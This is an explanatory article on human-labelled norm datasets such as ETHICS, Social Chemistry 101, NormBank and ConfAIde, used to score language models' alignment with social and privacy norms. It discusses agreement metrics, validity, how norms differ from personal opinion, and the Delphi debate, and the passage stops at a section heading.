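# Human-labelled norm datasets as measures of language-model alignment with social norms

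## What are human-labelled norm datasets, and how are models scored against them?

A norm dataset describes situations or actions and records human judgements of how acceptable, wrong or expected each one is. To test a language model, researchers give it each description and measure how often or how closely its answers match the human judgements. Much of the published evidence on whether models match people's everyday sense of right and wrong comes from these tests.

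A social norm is a rule of conduct that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to think they should. Researchers can't collect norms directly, so they ask a few people a question about a sentence and use the answers as a proxy for the norm. A model's score against those answers measures its alignment with the norm only if the answers represent the norm accurately.

### One item, from scenario to score

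Suppose a research team writes the description "reading a novel in church during the service" and shows it to five paid workers on a crowdsourcing site. The team asks how acceptable this is, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). The workers answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. (The numbers are invented, here and in the worked examples further on.)

Those five answers are the item's answer distribution. A distribution is awkward to score against, so benchmark builders usually reduce it to a gold label, the single answer that the benchmark treats as correct. Averaging the five answers gives a gold label of 2.4. If 1 and 2 count as "unacceptable", a majority vote labels reading in church "unacceptable", because three of the five workers chose 1 or 2. A rule requiring four votes out of five would exclude the item from the dataset.

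The model then receives the same description. It gets a point if it answers "unacceptable" and nothing if it answers as the fifth worker did, even though that worker was a valid member of the panel, the group of annotators whose judgements supply the labels. If the team asks for a number and the model gives 3, it misses the average by 0.6. The team repeats this over thousands of items and reports one figure, which doesn't show that the panel disagreed about church or whether any of the five workers had been to one recently.

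### The datasets behind current tests

Work in this area builds on four English-language datasets from 2020 to 2023. They are ETHICS (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*), Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020, *Social Chemistry 101*), the Commonsense Norm Bank (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*), and NormBank (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023, *NormBank*). The last two are separate projects despite their similar names.

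| Dataset | Size | Annotators' task | Annotators per item | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | over 130,000 examples | In the commonsense part: did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | 5 for most parts; 3 for virtue, 7 for utilitarianism | The agreed answer, where at least 4 of 5 agree (all 3 for virtue, a majority for utilitarianism) |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules from 104,000 situations | Write a rule of thumb; grade the action in it from "very bad" to "very good" | 1 for most rules; 50 each for a set of 400 | The annotation itself |
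| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million judgements | No new task | As in the source datasets | Carried over from the source datasets |
| NormBank | 155,000 norms | Describe circumstances that make a behaviour expected, okay or unexpected | 1 writer per norm | The category the writer was filling |

ETHICS has five parts, four of them named after ideas in moral philosophy: justice, deontology (duties), virtue ethics and utilitarianism (here, which of two events is more pleasant). The fifth, commonsense morality, is closest to everyday conduct. Workers wrote pairs of short first-person scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other, and other workers relabelled them. A scenario of the first kind might read, "I read a novel all through my cousin's funeral." For longer scenarios, Hendrycks and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether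 the poster behaved badly, keeping those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. They deliberately excluded moral dilemmas from ETHICS because they wanted clear cases.

Social Chemistry 101 starts from one-line situations, which Forbes and colleagues took from Reddit, the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short stories. Workers wrote rules inspired by each line, as though teaching a five-year-old how to behave, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." A worker then filled in a dozen attributes for each rule, answering questions that asked about different things. For the grade from "very bad" to "very good", workers were told to transcribe what the rule's author meant and leave out their own view. Another question asked what portion of people probably agree with the rule. A third asked how much cultural pressure "you (or those you know)" feel about the action. Someone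 who scores a model on Social Chemistry 101 has to pick one of these questions.

Jiang and colleagues built the Commonsense Norm Bank by pooling five existing datasets, including the two above, without collecting new judgements. They rewrote the entries into common formats. In one, the model gives a free-form verdict ("it's rude"), and in another it answers yes or no. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes a third, in which the model picks the more acceptable of two actions. They trained a model called Delphi on the bank, and it gave the correct judgement on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples, against 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. Both models have long been superseded. The comparison was also uneven, because Delphi had been trained on well over a million judgements in the same style as the test and GPT-3 had not. Part of the gap must come from Delphi's familiarity with how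 these sources phrase and label their entries.

For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues reversed the procedure by giving annotators a setting and a behaviour and asking for the circumstances that would make the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Given "church" and "reading", an annotator might write that reading is expected of the person giving the lesson, okay for someone waiting for the service to begin, and unexpected from a worshipper reading a thriller during the sermon. A single label on "reading in church" would lose these distinctions. However, the method also makes quality hard to check. Ziems and colleagues judged agreement between annotators a poor measure of quality for creative work of this kind, so they had outside raters review the results instead. The raters found 82.5 per cent of the gold entries sensible, but marked only around half as fully correct. Some disputes arose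 from differences in what people knew. For example, one annotator wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal at Cambodian New Year, and another, unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected.

These datasets and the models their builders tested are old by the standards of the field, but the labels are still in use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) recasts ETHICS and the Commonsense Norm Bank as classification tasks for newer models, and *JETHICS* (2025) reproduces the categories of ETHICS in Japanese, with nearly 20,000 commonsense items. Privacy researchers have used the same method in datasets such as ConfAIde, which draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its social context.

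### The arithmetic of agreement

A benchmark, as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, break it down, consists of inputs, desired outputs and some method of assessing performance. For yes-or-no labels the usual method is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{answers that match the gold label}}{\text{all answers}}$$

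A model that matches 80 gold labels out of 100 has an accuracy of 80 per cent. How good that is depends on the score expected from guessing. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, guessing scores 50 per cent. In the justice and deontology parts, it scores only 6.3 per cent, because Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit only when a model got every example in a related group right. RoBERTa-large (a 2019 system from Facebook) scored 90.4 per cent on commonsense and 56.7 per cent on justice. Because the two parts are scored differently, these numbers alone don't show that the model was worse at judging justice than commonsense morality.

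Where the labels are ratings, researchers mostly report correlations. Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. With $h_i$ for the human average on item $i$, $m_i$ for the model's rating, and bars for the means over all items,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, looks only at the order of the items. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's rank in the human list and its rank in the model's, and there are $n$ items with no ties,

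$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two ratings, in points on the scale, so lower is better:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Four items are enough to make these measures disagree.

| | Human average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting in a library | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading a novel in church | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
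| Eating on a bus | 3.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Chatting at a party | 4.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *Pearson* | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| *Spearman* | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Mean absolute error* | | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Model A has the higher Pearson correlation, Model B has the lower mean absolute error, and their Spearman correlations are equal. Model A rates every item 0.6 points more leniently than the panel does. A constant shift doesn't change a correlation, so Model A's Pearson correlation is 1.00 even though it rates reading in church as neutral and the panel leans against it.

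None of these figures allows for lucky agreement. Cohen's kappa does. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance given how often each uses each label, and divides by the room that was left for improvement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If 80 of 100 gold labels are "acceptable" and 20 are "unacceptable", a model that always answers "acceptable" has an accuracy of 80 per cent. Its chance agreement is also 80 per cent, so its kappa is zero, as it should be for a model that gives the same answer to every item. A model that uses the two labels in the same 80–20 proportion and matches 88 of the gold labels has a chance agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a kappa of (0.88 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.63. The two models differ by only eight points in accuracy, even though only the second distinguishes between acceptable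 and unacceptable items.

Kappa serves equally well for comparing two annotators with each other. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha goes further, to any number of annotators, gaps in the data, and ratings on a scale. It compares the disagreement within items, $D_o$, with the disagreement $D_e$ among all the ratings thrown together:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

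For ratings on a scale, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. If two annotators give reading in church a 2 and a 3, and eating on a bus a 4 and a 5, the squared difference within each item is 1, so $D_o = 1$. Pooling the four ratings gives six possible pairs with an average squared difference of 20/6, or 3.33, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.33 = 0.70. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that ratings of the same item are no more alike than ratings picked at random from the pool.

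### Reliability, validity and the inference under test

Agreement among annotators helps indicate a label's reliability, which is the extent to which repeated measurement would give the same result. If five more workers from the same pool rated reading in church and their average was 2.5, the label would be fairly steady. If their average was 3.8, a model's score on that item would depend partly on which five workers had supplied the original ratings.

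Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. Labels can be very consistent and still lack it, for instance if they record workers' own attitudes instead of the social norm. A thousand workers might consistently report that they personally would not mind someone reading in church, even though they all know that the congregation would.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have checked validity in two ways. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Ratings of conduct in church, for example, should match what churchgoers say is expected of them and what draws disapproval from others there. Discriminant validity means that the measure does not also pick up something else. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a 2021 response to the Delphi work, found problems with discriminant validity in the Commonsense Norm Bank and the verdicts Delphi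 learned from it. Delphi calls drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad" and tells Mormons that they shouldn't drink coffee. The first is medical advice and the second is a rule of a particular church, so getting both right shows that a system knows about allergies and Mormon rules.

ETHICS has a similar weakness, in that a model can earn a fair part of its score on the ordinary test by noticing which words tend to appear in scenarios labelled wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the dataset, note that the commonsense task can be seen as a hard version of sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text sounds positive or negative. Their simplest baseline, which averages the words of a scenario and ignores their order, scored 62.9 per cent on the ordinary test. On a harder test, from which they had removed items that simple models found easy, it scored 44.0 per cent, worse than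 chance. RoBERTa-large fell from 90.4 to 63.4 per cent. Another of their models, BERT-base, scored 86.5 per cent on the ordinary test, but changing a character's name from Lauren to Ruth in one scenario lowered its probability of "clearly wrong" from 55 to 46 per cent, which reversed its verdict.

A model's agreement with the labels shows that it is aligned with the norm only if several conditions hold. The labels have to record what a group expects of its members, not just what the annotators happen to like. Another panel of the same kind would have to produce roughly the same labels. The items have to be a fair sample of the situations that the norm covers. And agreement on verdicts has to carry over to what the model does when nobody is asking it for a verdict. If any of these conditions fails, the score still measures agreement with the dataset, but it doesn't show that the model is aligned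 with the norm.

Scoring a model on several norm datasets reduces reliance on any one of them, but the datasets often share flaws. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that many flawed mathematics tests taken together should estimate a system's mathematical ability better than any one of them. That holds if the flaws are independent. The Commonsense Norm Bank, however, contains labels from both ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, so good scores on all three partly reflect the same labels.

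### How often anyone checks

Benchmark builders generally do little to check validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, a problem the reviewers found often in alignment benchmarks. Where two experts reviewed the same paper, their chance-corrected agreement averaged a moderate 0.52, so the percentages are best taken as rough. Still, 16.0 per cent is low enough that even a large error would leave most articles without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

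The review ends in eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure it and nothing else.
3. Sample the items so that they represent the task.
4. Own up to the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, meaning that test items leak into training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity openly.

Several of Bean and colleagues' recommendations apply directly to norm datasets. The Commonsense Norm Bank consists entirely of reused data. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so its items have had years to enter training sets. On statistics, Bean and colleagues ask for metrics that capture the variability of subjective labels, whereas accuracy against a majority vote reduces those labels to a single point and relies on exact matches.

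Social scientists also compare language models with human labels, but they do so to check whether they can trust a model to label posts or survey answers. This comparison, too, depends on the gold label. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed eight flagship journals and found 27 papers that used models this way, covering 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of the tasks. When researchers did validate, they overwhelmingly checked convergent validity by comparing the model's output with an accepted set of labels, and for 28 tasks they checked only one aspect of validity. They most often used percentage agreement and simple measures of association such as Pearson's correlation, which do not account for chance.

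Thirty of the 50 tasks relied on human gold labels. Five of the 27 papers, covering six tasks, did not report how well their human coders agreed with one another, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. These are small numbers, but the papers appeared in leading journals in disciplines that have taught coder agreement for decades. Without that figure, a model's score against the gold labels is very hard to interpret. A model that matches the gold label on 80 per cent of items has done poorly if two human coders would agree on 95 per cent, but about as well as anyone could ask if they would agree on only 80 per cent.

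## Do annotators' labels record social norms or personal opinions?

Annotators who are asked whether an action is wrong may answer with what they think, what they suppose most people think, or what they know would draw disapproval. These answers often agree, but when they differ, the gold label can be the opposite of the norm.

### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what people believe about one another. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a group if a large enough part of the group meets two conditions:

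1. They know that R exists and that it applies to S.
2. They prefer to follow R in S, provided they believe that enough of the group follows it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of the group expects them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the second belief has to include the possibility of punishment.

The preference for following a social norm is conditional. Bicchieri tests for this by asking whether someone would still want to follow the rule if they believed that others didn't follow it, or didn't expect them to. She would brush her teeth whatever other people did, so brushing is a habit. Moral rules can be unconditional too. Someone who refuses to kick a dog would presumably still refuse if everyone around them kicked dogs. But a person who waits in a queue may well stop waiting once everyone else pushes in, which would make queuing a social norm.

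In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe empirical expectations as first-order beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations as second-order beliefs about what others believe ought to be done. The two can conflict, as in Bicchieri and Xiao's (2008) example of systemic corruption, where people may expect officials to take bribes and also believe that the public condemns bribery.

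Nothing in the definition requires people to approve of the rule. Bicchieri expects some norms to survive even though most of the people who follow them dislike them. (She also reserves "social norm" for rules that can cost the follower something, and classes etiquette as convention. Norm datasets contain both, but conventions depend on expectations too, so labels face much the same problem.)

### Three questions that sound alike

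Suppose an American student visits a Japanese classmate's family in Chicago. The student doesn't think it's wrong to keep shoes on indoors. Most people probably don't either, if "most people" means Americans. But the others in the home would expect the student to take them off.

The first question asks for a personal normative belief, and the second asks for an estimate of opinion in an unnamed group. Only the third asks about normative expectations in a particular setting, and only its answer would help the student. Five students like this one would all vote that wearing shoes indoors is acceptable. Privacy preferences differ from privacy norms in a similar way.

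Social norms and personal opinions can also differ within a single group. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people behave alike in public and each wrongly believes that their private view is unusual. In Bicchieri's example, many women in a community dislike wearing a veil. Each woman sees the others wearing one, takes this as a sign of religious conviction, and concludes that everyone expects her to do the same.

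A hypothetical example illustrates how this affects a gold label. In an office of 100 employees, nobody leaves before the manager does. A researcher asks the employees to rate leaving at five o'clock while the manager is still at work, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable).

| Question | Answers | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How acceptable is it? | 80 employees say 4, 20 say 2 | 3.6 | Acceptable |
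| How acceptable would most of your colleagues say it is? | 10 employees say 4, 90 say 2 | 2.2 | Unacceptable |

The norm in this office is to stay. Employees follow it because they see everyone else staying and believe their colleagues would disapprove if they left. A benchmark built from the first question would mark a model wrong for answering that the norm is to stay.

Requiring high agreement among annotators doesn't solve the problem. For the commonsense part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues kept an item only when at least four of five annotators agreed on its label. If a researcher applied that rule to five employees drawn at random, the researcher would keep the item with the label "acceptable" about 74 per cent of the time and almost never with the label "unacceptable".

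The second question can also mislead. Taken literally, it has a factual answer, which 90 of the 100 employees get wrong because most of their colleagues would in fact say 4. Yet their wrong answers describe the norm better than the correct one does. A model that knew everyone's private opinion would therefore answer the question correctly but give bad advice about when to go home.

Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Some may have been giving the interviewer the respectable answer about themselves. Either way, a dataset that averaged those answers would not have recorded what the landlords expected of one another.

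### Paying people to match each other

A survey can ask about expectations directly, but respondents have no particular reason to put their own opinions aside. In 2013 the economists Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, gave them a reason. Their method works as follows:

1. Respondents read about a situation and see a list of everything the person in it could do.
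2. They learn that the researchers will draw one action at random and pay a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating in the session.
3. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because respondents might have converged on it merely for being in the middle.
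4. The researchers convert the ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The average for an action $a$, written $N(a)$, is its measured social appropriateness.

The bonus turns the survey into a coordination game. Any rating can earn the bonus if enough others choose it, so respondents need an answer they can all expect each other to give, and a shared norm provides one. An employee in the invented office who sees nothing wrong with leaving at five would still do best to rate it inappropriate.

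Krupka and Weber tried the method on the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, the dictator starts with all the money and can give some away. In a "bully" version, each player starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions, but the 199 raters judged them differently. Keeping $8 scored −0.44 when the dictator gave $2 and −0.67 when the dictator took $3. Keeping $6 scored 0.14 (mildly appropriate) in the standard game and −0.09 (mildly inappropriate) in the bully game.

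To find out whether the ratings had anything to do with conduct, Krupka and Weber had 106 other people play as dictators for real money. They modelled the value of an action to a player as

$$u(a) = \beta\,\pi(a) + \gamma N(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the money the player keeps, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights that players put on money and on appropriateness. The ratings implied that taking only part of the other player's money would be unattractive, so bullies should either split equally or take everything. Players mostly did. In the bully game, 28 per cent left the other player between $1 and $4, compared with 46 per cent in the standard game. Moving from a very inappropriate action ($N = -1$) to a very appropriate one ($N = 1$) was worth $2\gamma/\beta$, or $5.66, to the average player. The raters never played these games, so they weren't justifying choices of their own.

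Later researchers checked whether the result depends on who does the rating. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the measured norms were stable across the three groups. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, which vary between countries, and changed whose ratings respondents had to match. Their question therefore specified a reference group, which most norm datasets don't do.

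*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding test of the Krupka–Weber method, is less favourable to it. The study repeated the giving-and-taking experiment with 751 people in the United States and got the same basic result, but almost half of those assigned to the Krupka–Weber method failed a comprehension question on the first try. Their confusion is understandable, since the method asks participants what they themselves believe is appropriate and then pays them for matching everyone else. Offering the bonus made no significant difference to the ratings. The ratings that best predicted the behaviour of the original 106 players came from people who were simply asked how socially appropriate each action was.

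That last finding rests on a narrow margin. Direct ratings scored 417.8 on a standard index of fit (AIC, where lower is better), and Krupka–Weber ratings from the same study scored 419.6. Huffman and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Aycinena and co-authors, in which the Krupka–Weber method predicted behaviour best. Neither method is clearly better at predicting behaviour, at least when people divide small sums of money.

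### What the datasets asked

The builders of norm datasets did not pay annotators to match each other. They asked a variety of questions, sometimes within one dataset.

| Dataset and item | What annotators had to decide | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | The annotator's own verdict |
| ETHICS, justice | Whether they could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving this justification | A guess about other people's reasoning |
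| ETHICS, utilitarianism | Which event is more pleasant for a typical person from the US | A guess about other people's feelings |
| Social Chemistry 101, social judgement | Which grade matches the judgement in the rule | The rule writer's verdict |
| Social Chemistry 101, anticipated agreement | What portion of people probably agree | A guess about other people's opinions |
| Social Chemistry 101, cultural pressure | How much pressure they, or people they know, feel | Perceived pressure |
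| NormBank | When a behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected | Duty, frequency or both |

The anticipated-agreement item looks most like a question about shared standards. Forbes and colleagues gave annotators five bands, from under 1 per cent of people to over 90 per cent, but didn't specify which people. Their dataset is meant to cover English-speaking cultures in North America, but *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) describes the same item as an estimate for the world population. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asks language models the same question and doesn't define "people" either. An annotator thinking of their neighbours and one thinking of the whole world could give different answers about running a blender at 5am and both be right.

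A second flaw in the anticipated-agreement item is that Forbes and colleagues let annotators use it to mark their own disagreement, which they couldn't record in the social-judgement grade. A low rating can therefore mean either that few people agree or that the annotator disagrees.

Cultural pressure comes closer to a normative expectation, because it concerns what other people push someone to do. Forbes and colleagues told annotators that the pressure could come from family, friends, community or society at large, and asked them to rate it by their own feelings, so each annotator could think of a different group. It is still probably the best item in the dataset for measuring a social norm, and a model that did well on the social-judgement item might do badly on it. Forbes and colleagues found that annotators rated some actions as morally neutral but felt strong pressure about them.

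In NormBank, Ziems and colleagues defined "expected" behaviour as "required by duty or anticipated with high probability", which combines duty and probability, two things that Bicchieri separates. Driving slightly over the speed limit on an empty motorway is highly probable, though no duty requires it. Nobody would mind someone doing a jigsaw puzzle in an airport lounge, but it is improbable. Readers therefore can't tell from the labels "expected" and "unexpected" whether an annotator was thinking of a rule or a habit.

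Even when it is clear what the labels record, researchers may ask the model for something different. For the justice and deontology parts of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether most people would believe a statement was reasonable. For short commonsense items, they had it complete a sentence with "wrong" or "not wrong". GPT-3's average score therefore combines predictions of people's opinions with moral verdicts.

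### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Some of this confusion arises because researchers haven't decided what disagreement between annotators means. Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways of labelling subjective text, and *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) extends the distinction to data for aligning language models. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write detailed guidelines and ask annotators to apply them regardless of their own beliefs. A platform that needs to enforce its hate-speech policy consistently would use this approach and treat disagreement as error. In descriptive annotation, researchers leave the concept open to learn how people's views vary. A study of what different people find hateful would take this approach and report disagreement among its results.

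ETHICS mixes descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Its commonsense question is descriptive because it leaves the meaning of "clearly wrong" to the annotator's judgement, but discarding items with too much disagreement is prescriptive. Social Chemistry 101 is prescriptive when workers are told to transcribe a rule's verdict and descriptive when they report their own feelings. Kirk and colleagues want dataset builders to state whether they are studying disagreement or trying to remove it. For norm datasets, that would at least show whether a majority vote is a sensible summary of the labels.

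To record a norm, researchers have to ask annotators what a named group expects. Choosing between descriptive and prescriptive annotation isn't enough, because descriptive annotation of the question "is this wrong?" collects personal opinions, and prescriptive annotation records the guideline writer's view. Researchers who ask about a group's expectations can still let annotators give different answers, since members of a group often differ in what they think it expects.

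### The dispute over Delphi

This question became a public argument because of Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank. They presented Delphi as a descriptive model that predicts how people judge everyday situations, and did not claim that those judgements are right. A critic can accept that aim and still object to how the system uses the judgements.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi turns averaged opinions into moral verdicts. A user who types in an action is told "it's wrong", but not whose opinion this is, how many people shared it or what situation they had in mind. On this view, building a system that answers this way takes the ethical position that the typical annotator's view is correct. They also pointed out that if Delphi is a study of what people believe, its annotators may count as research participants,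 and a university ethics board might need to oversee the work. If the annotators are only labelling data, it's less clear that the result describes anyone's beliefs.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for modelling people's judgements and that nobody should use it for moral advice. In the later journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, they describe Delphi more specifically as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the US.

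Naming the population is an improvement and partly answers the objection, because a prediction about Americans can be accurate or inaccurate without having moral authority. But readers will still take "it's wrong" as a moral judgment, even if there is a disclaimer elsewhere. "Most US annotators would call this wrong" would have matched the stated aim much better.

The descriptive claim has its own difficulty, because Delphi's training data mix different kinds of judgement. Besides ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, the data include Scruples, whose annotators picked the less ethical of two actions, and Moral Stories, whose annotators wrote stories containing one moral and one immoral act. Once these are converted to a common format, "it's wrong" might stand for a panel's vote, a comparison between two actions or one writer's idea of a bad deed in a story. Delphi predicts a blend of these judgements,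 so it's hard to say which social fact its predictions describe.

Labels are harder to read as social norms when the context is missing. Ziems and colleagues cite Talat's criticism of systems that act as universal oracles, and report that Delphi judged yelling, heavy breathing and asking someone about their sex life to be inappropriate. In NormBank, it is fine to yell on a roller coaster, to breathe heavily on a running track, and for a doctor to ask about a patient's sex life at a routine check-up. People on a roller coaster don't expect each other to keep quiet, so a verdict on yelling in general doesn't correspond to any one group's norm.

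### Is an appropriateness rating already a report of the norm?

Some researchers think direct ratings capture norms well enough, because people asked how appropriate something is will consult the shared standard anyway. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) rely on this argument in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, which compares models' predictions with average ratings of 555 everyday scenarios. On their account, someone who rates laughing at a job interview is mainly estimating what their culture accepts. Averaging many such estimates should cancel out individual errors and leave the norm.

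The experiment by Huffman and colleagues gives this some support, since direct ratings showed the same difference between giving and taking as the matching game did, and predicted behaviour at least as well. However, its wording directed raters to other people's views by defining "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is the correct or ethical thing to do. Annotators for ETHICS judged whether the narrator did something "clearly wrong", which gave them much less reason to consider what anyone else thought.

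Direct ratings also gave different results from the other methods. For divisions that favoured the dictator, taking scored 0.22 points below giving in the paid matching game and 0.43 points below it in direct ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Huffman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about other people's guesses blurred the matching game's results. Raters may also have added their own disapproval to the direct ratings, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

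Strimling and colleagues support their argument with research on pluralistic ignorance, which shows that people try to infer others' attitudes. But people in pluralistic ignorance hold one view themselves and attribute another to everyone else, so they could report either. In the invented office, the average rating would be near 2.2 if employees reported the standard they perceive, and near 3.6 if they reported their own opinion. The argument requires people to report the perceived standard, and whether they do probably depends on how the question is asked.

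Huffman and colleagues themselves caution against direct ratings where norms are contested, because personal views are then more likely to differ from the common one and raters may give whichever answer makes them look good. The argument is therefore safest for items like kicking a dog, where opinion and norm agree and it hardly matters which the label records. For other items, dataset builders could cheaply test whether the two agree by asking half of a panel for their own view and the other half what most members of a named group would say. If the averages differ, the builders need to decide which one they meant to measure before they score a model against either.

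## Can crowd ratings stand in for privacy norms?

Privacy researchers have a particular reason to distinguish norms from opinions, because many of them test language models against Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context. By that standard, a gold label based on people's opinions is accurate only to the extent that those opinions match the norm.

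### One flow and its five parameters

Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a rash during a check-up. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) list the five parameters needed to fully describe this flow of information, and warn that omitting any of them makes the analysis inconclusive.

| Parameter | Telling the doctor | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patient | Doctor |
| Recipient | Doctor | Insurance company |
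| Subject (the person the information is about) | Patient | Patient |
| Information type | Medical | Medical |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it travels) | In confidence, for a check-up | For marketing |

Patients routinely tell doctors about rashes, but a doctor who passed that information to an insurer for marketing would violate the norms of medicine. A filter that blocked all medical information would block both disclosures.

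To apply the theory, researchers describe the flow, identify the established norms of its context, and check whether the flow breaks them. If it does, they still have to ask whether the flow is legitimate, because a new practice can improve on the norm it breaks, and an established norm can be unjust. They consider who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness and democracy, and whether it serves the purposes of the context, such as treating the sick. A survey can help researchers identify the norms, but it can't settle whether a norm should be kept.

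### How ConfAIde gets its labels

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, the best-known attempt to turn this theory into a test. ConfAIde has four tiers of increasing complexity.

| Tier | Item | Items | Human label | GPT-4's correlation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A type of information, such as the state of your health | 10 | Average of five ratings | 0.86 |
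| 2a | A flow described in one sentence | 98 | Average of five ratings | 0.47 |
| 2b | The same flow, told as a short story | 98 | Average of five ratings | 0.76 |
| 3 | Someone who knows a secret has a reason to reveal it | 270 | Majority of five votes | 0.10 |
| 4 | A meeting transcript with a secret and an announcement | 20 | None | None |

The lower tiers follow a 2016 legal study by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, who built vignettes, or short descriptions, from a template so that they could vary one element at a time. Mireshghallah and colleagues made 98 vignettes by combining seven information types, seven collectors (such as a doctor, a clothing store or a search website) and two kinds of use, commercial and non-commercial. One vignette begins, "Information about the state of your health is collected by your doctor".

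In one tier 3 scenario, Emma knows that Oliver once had a rare blood disease, and they have agreed to keep it secret. Jack then tells Emma that he has the same disease and is frightened. Annotators chose between a reply that reveals Oliver's secret and a generic one that doesn't, while the models had to write Emma's reply.

For the first two tiers, the annotators and the models answered different questions. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave their own opinion of each item, while the models had to predict how sensitive "people" would consider the information, or how much people would agree that a flow met their privacy expectations. Mireshghallah and colleagues sensibly chose this wording to avoid treating a model as though it had its own opinions. The average of several personal opinions is a fair target for a prediction about people, but it measures only the workers' personal normative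 beliefs, and nobody asked them what patients and doctors expect of each other.

The averages seem fairly repeatable. They correlated at 0.85 with the 2016 study's results, even though individual workers agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 to 0.34 on the first two tiers. But as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out, Martin and Nissenbaum deliberately collected individual preferences, to compare their results with earlier studies. Martin and Nissenbaum also cut the flow down to three factors to keep the vignettes readable, and said that a full version would need all five parameters. The vignette about the doctor doesn't specify whether the health information came from the patient, a pharmacy, a fitness app or some other sender, so two workers who imagined different senders might give different ratings without disagreeing about any norm.

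### What the fall from 0.8 to 0.1 shows

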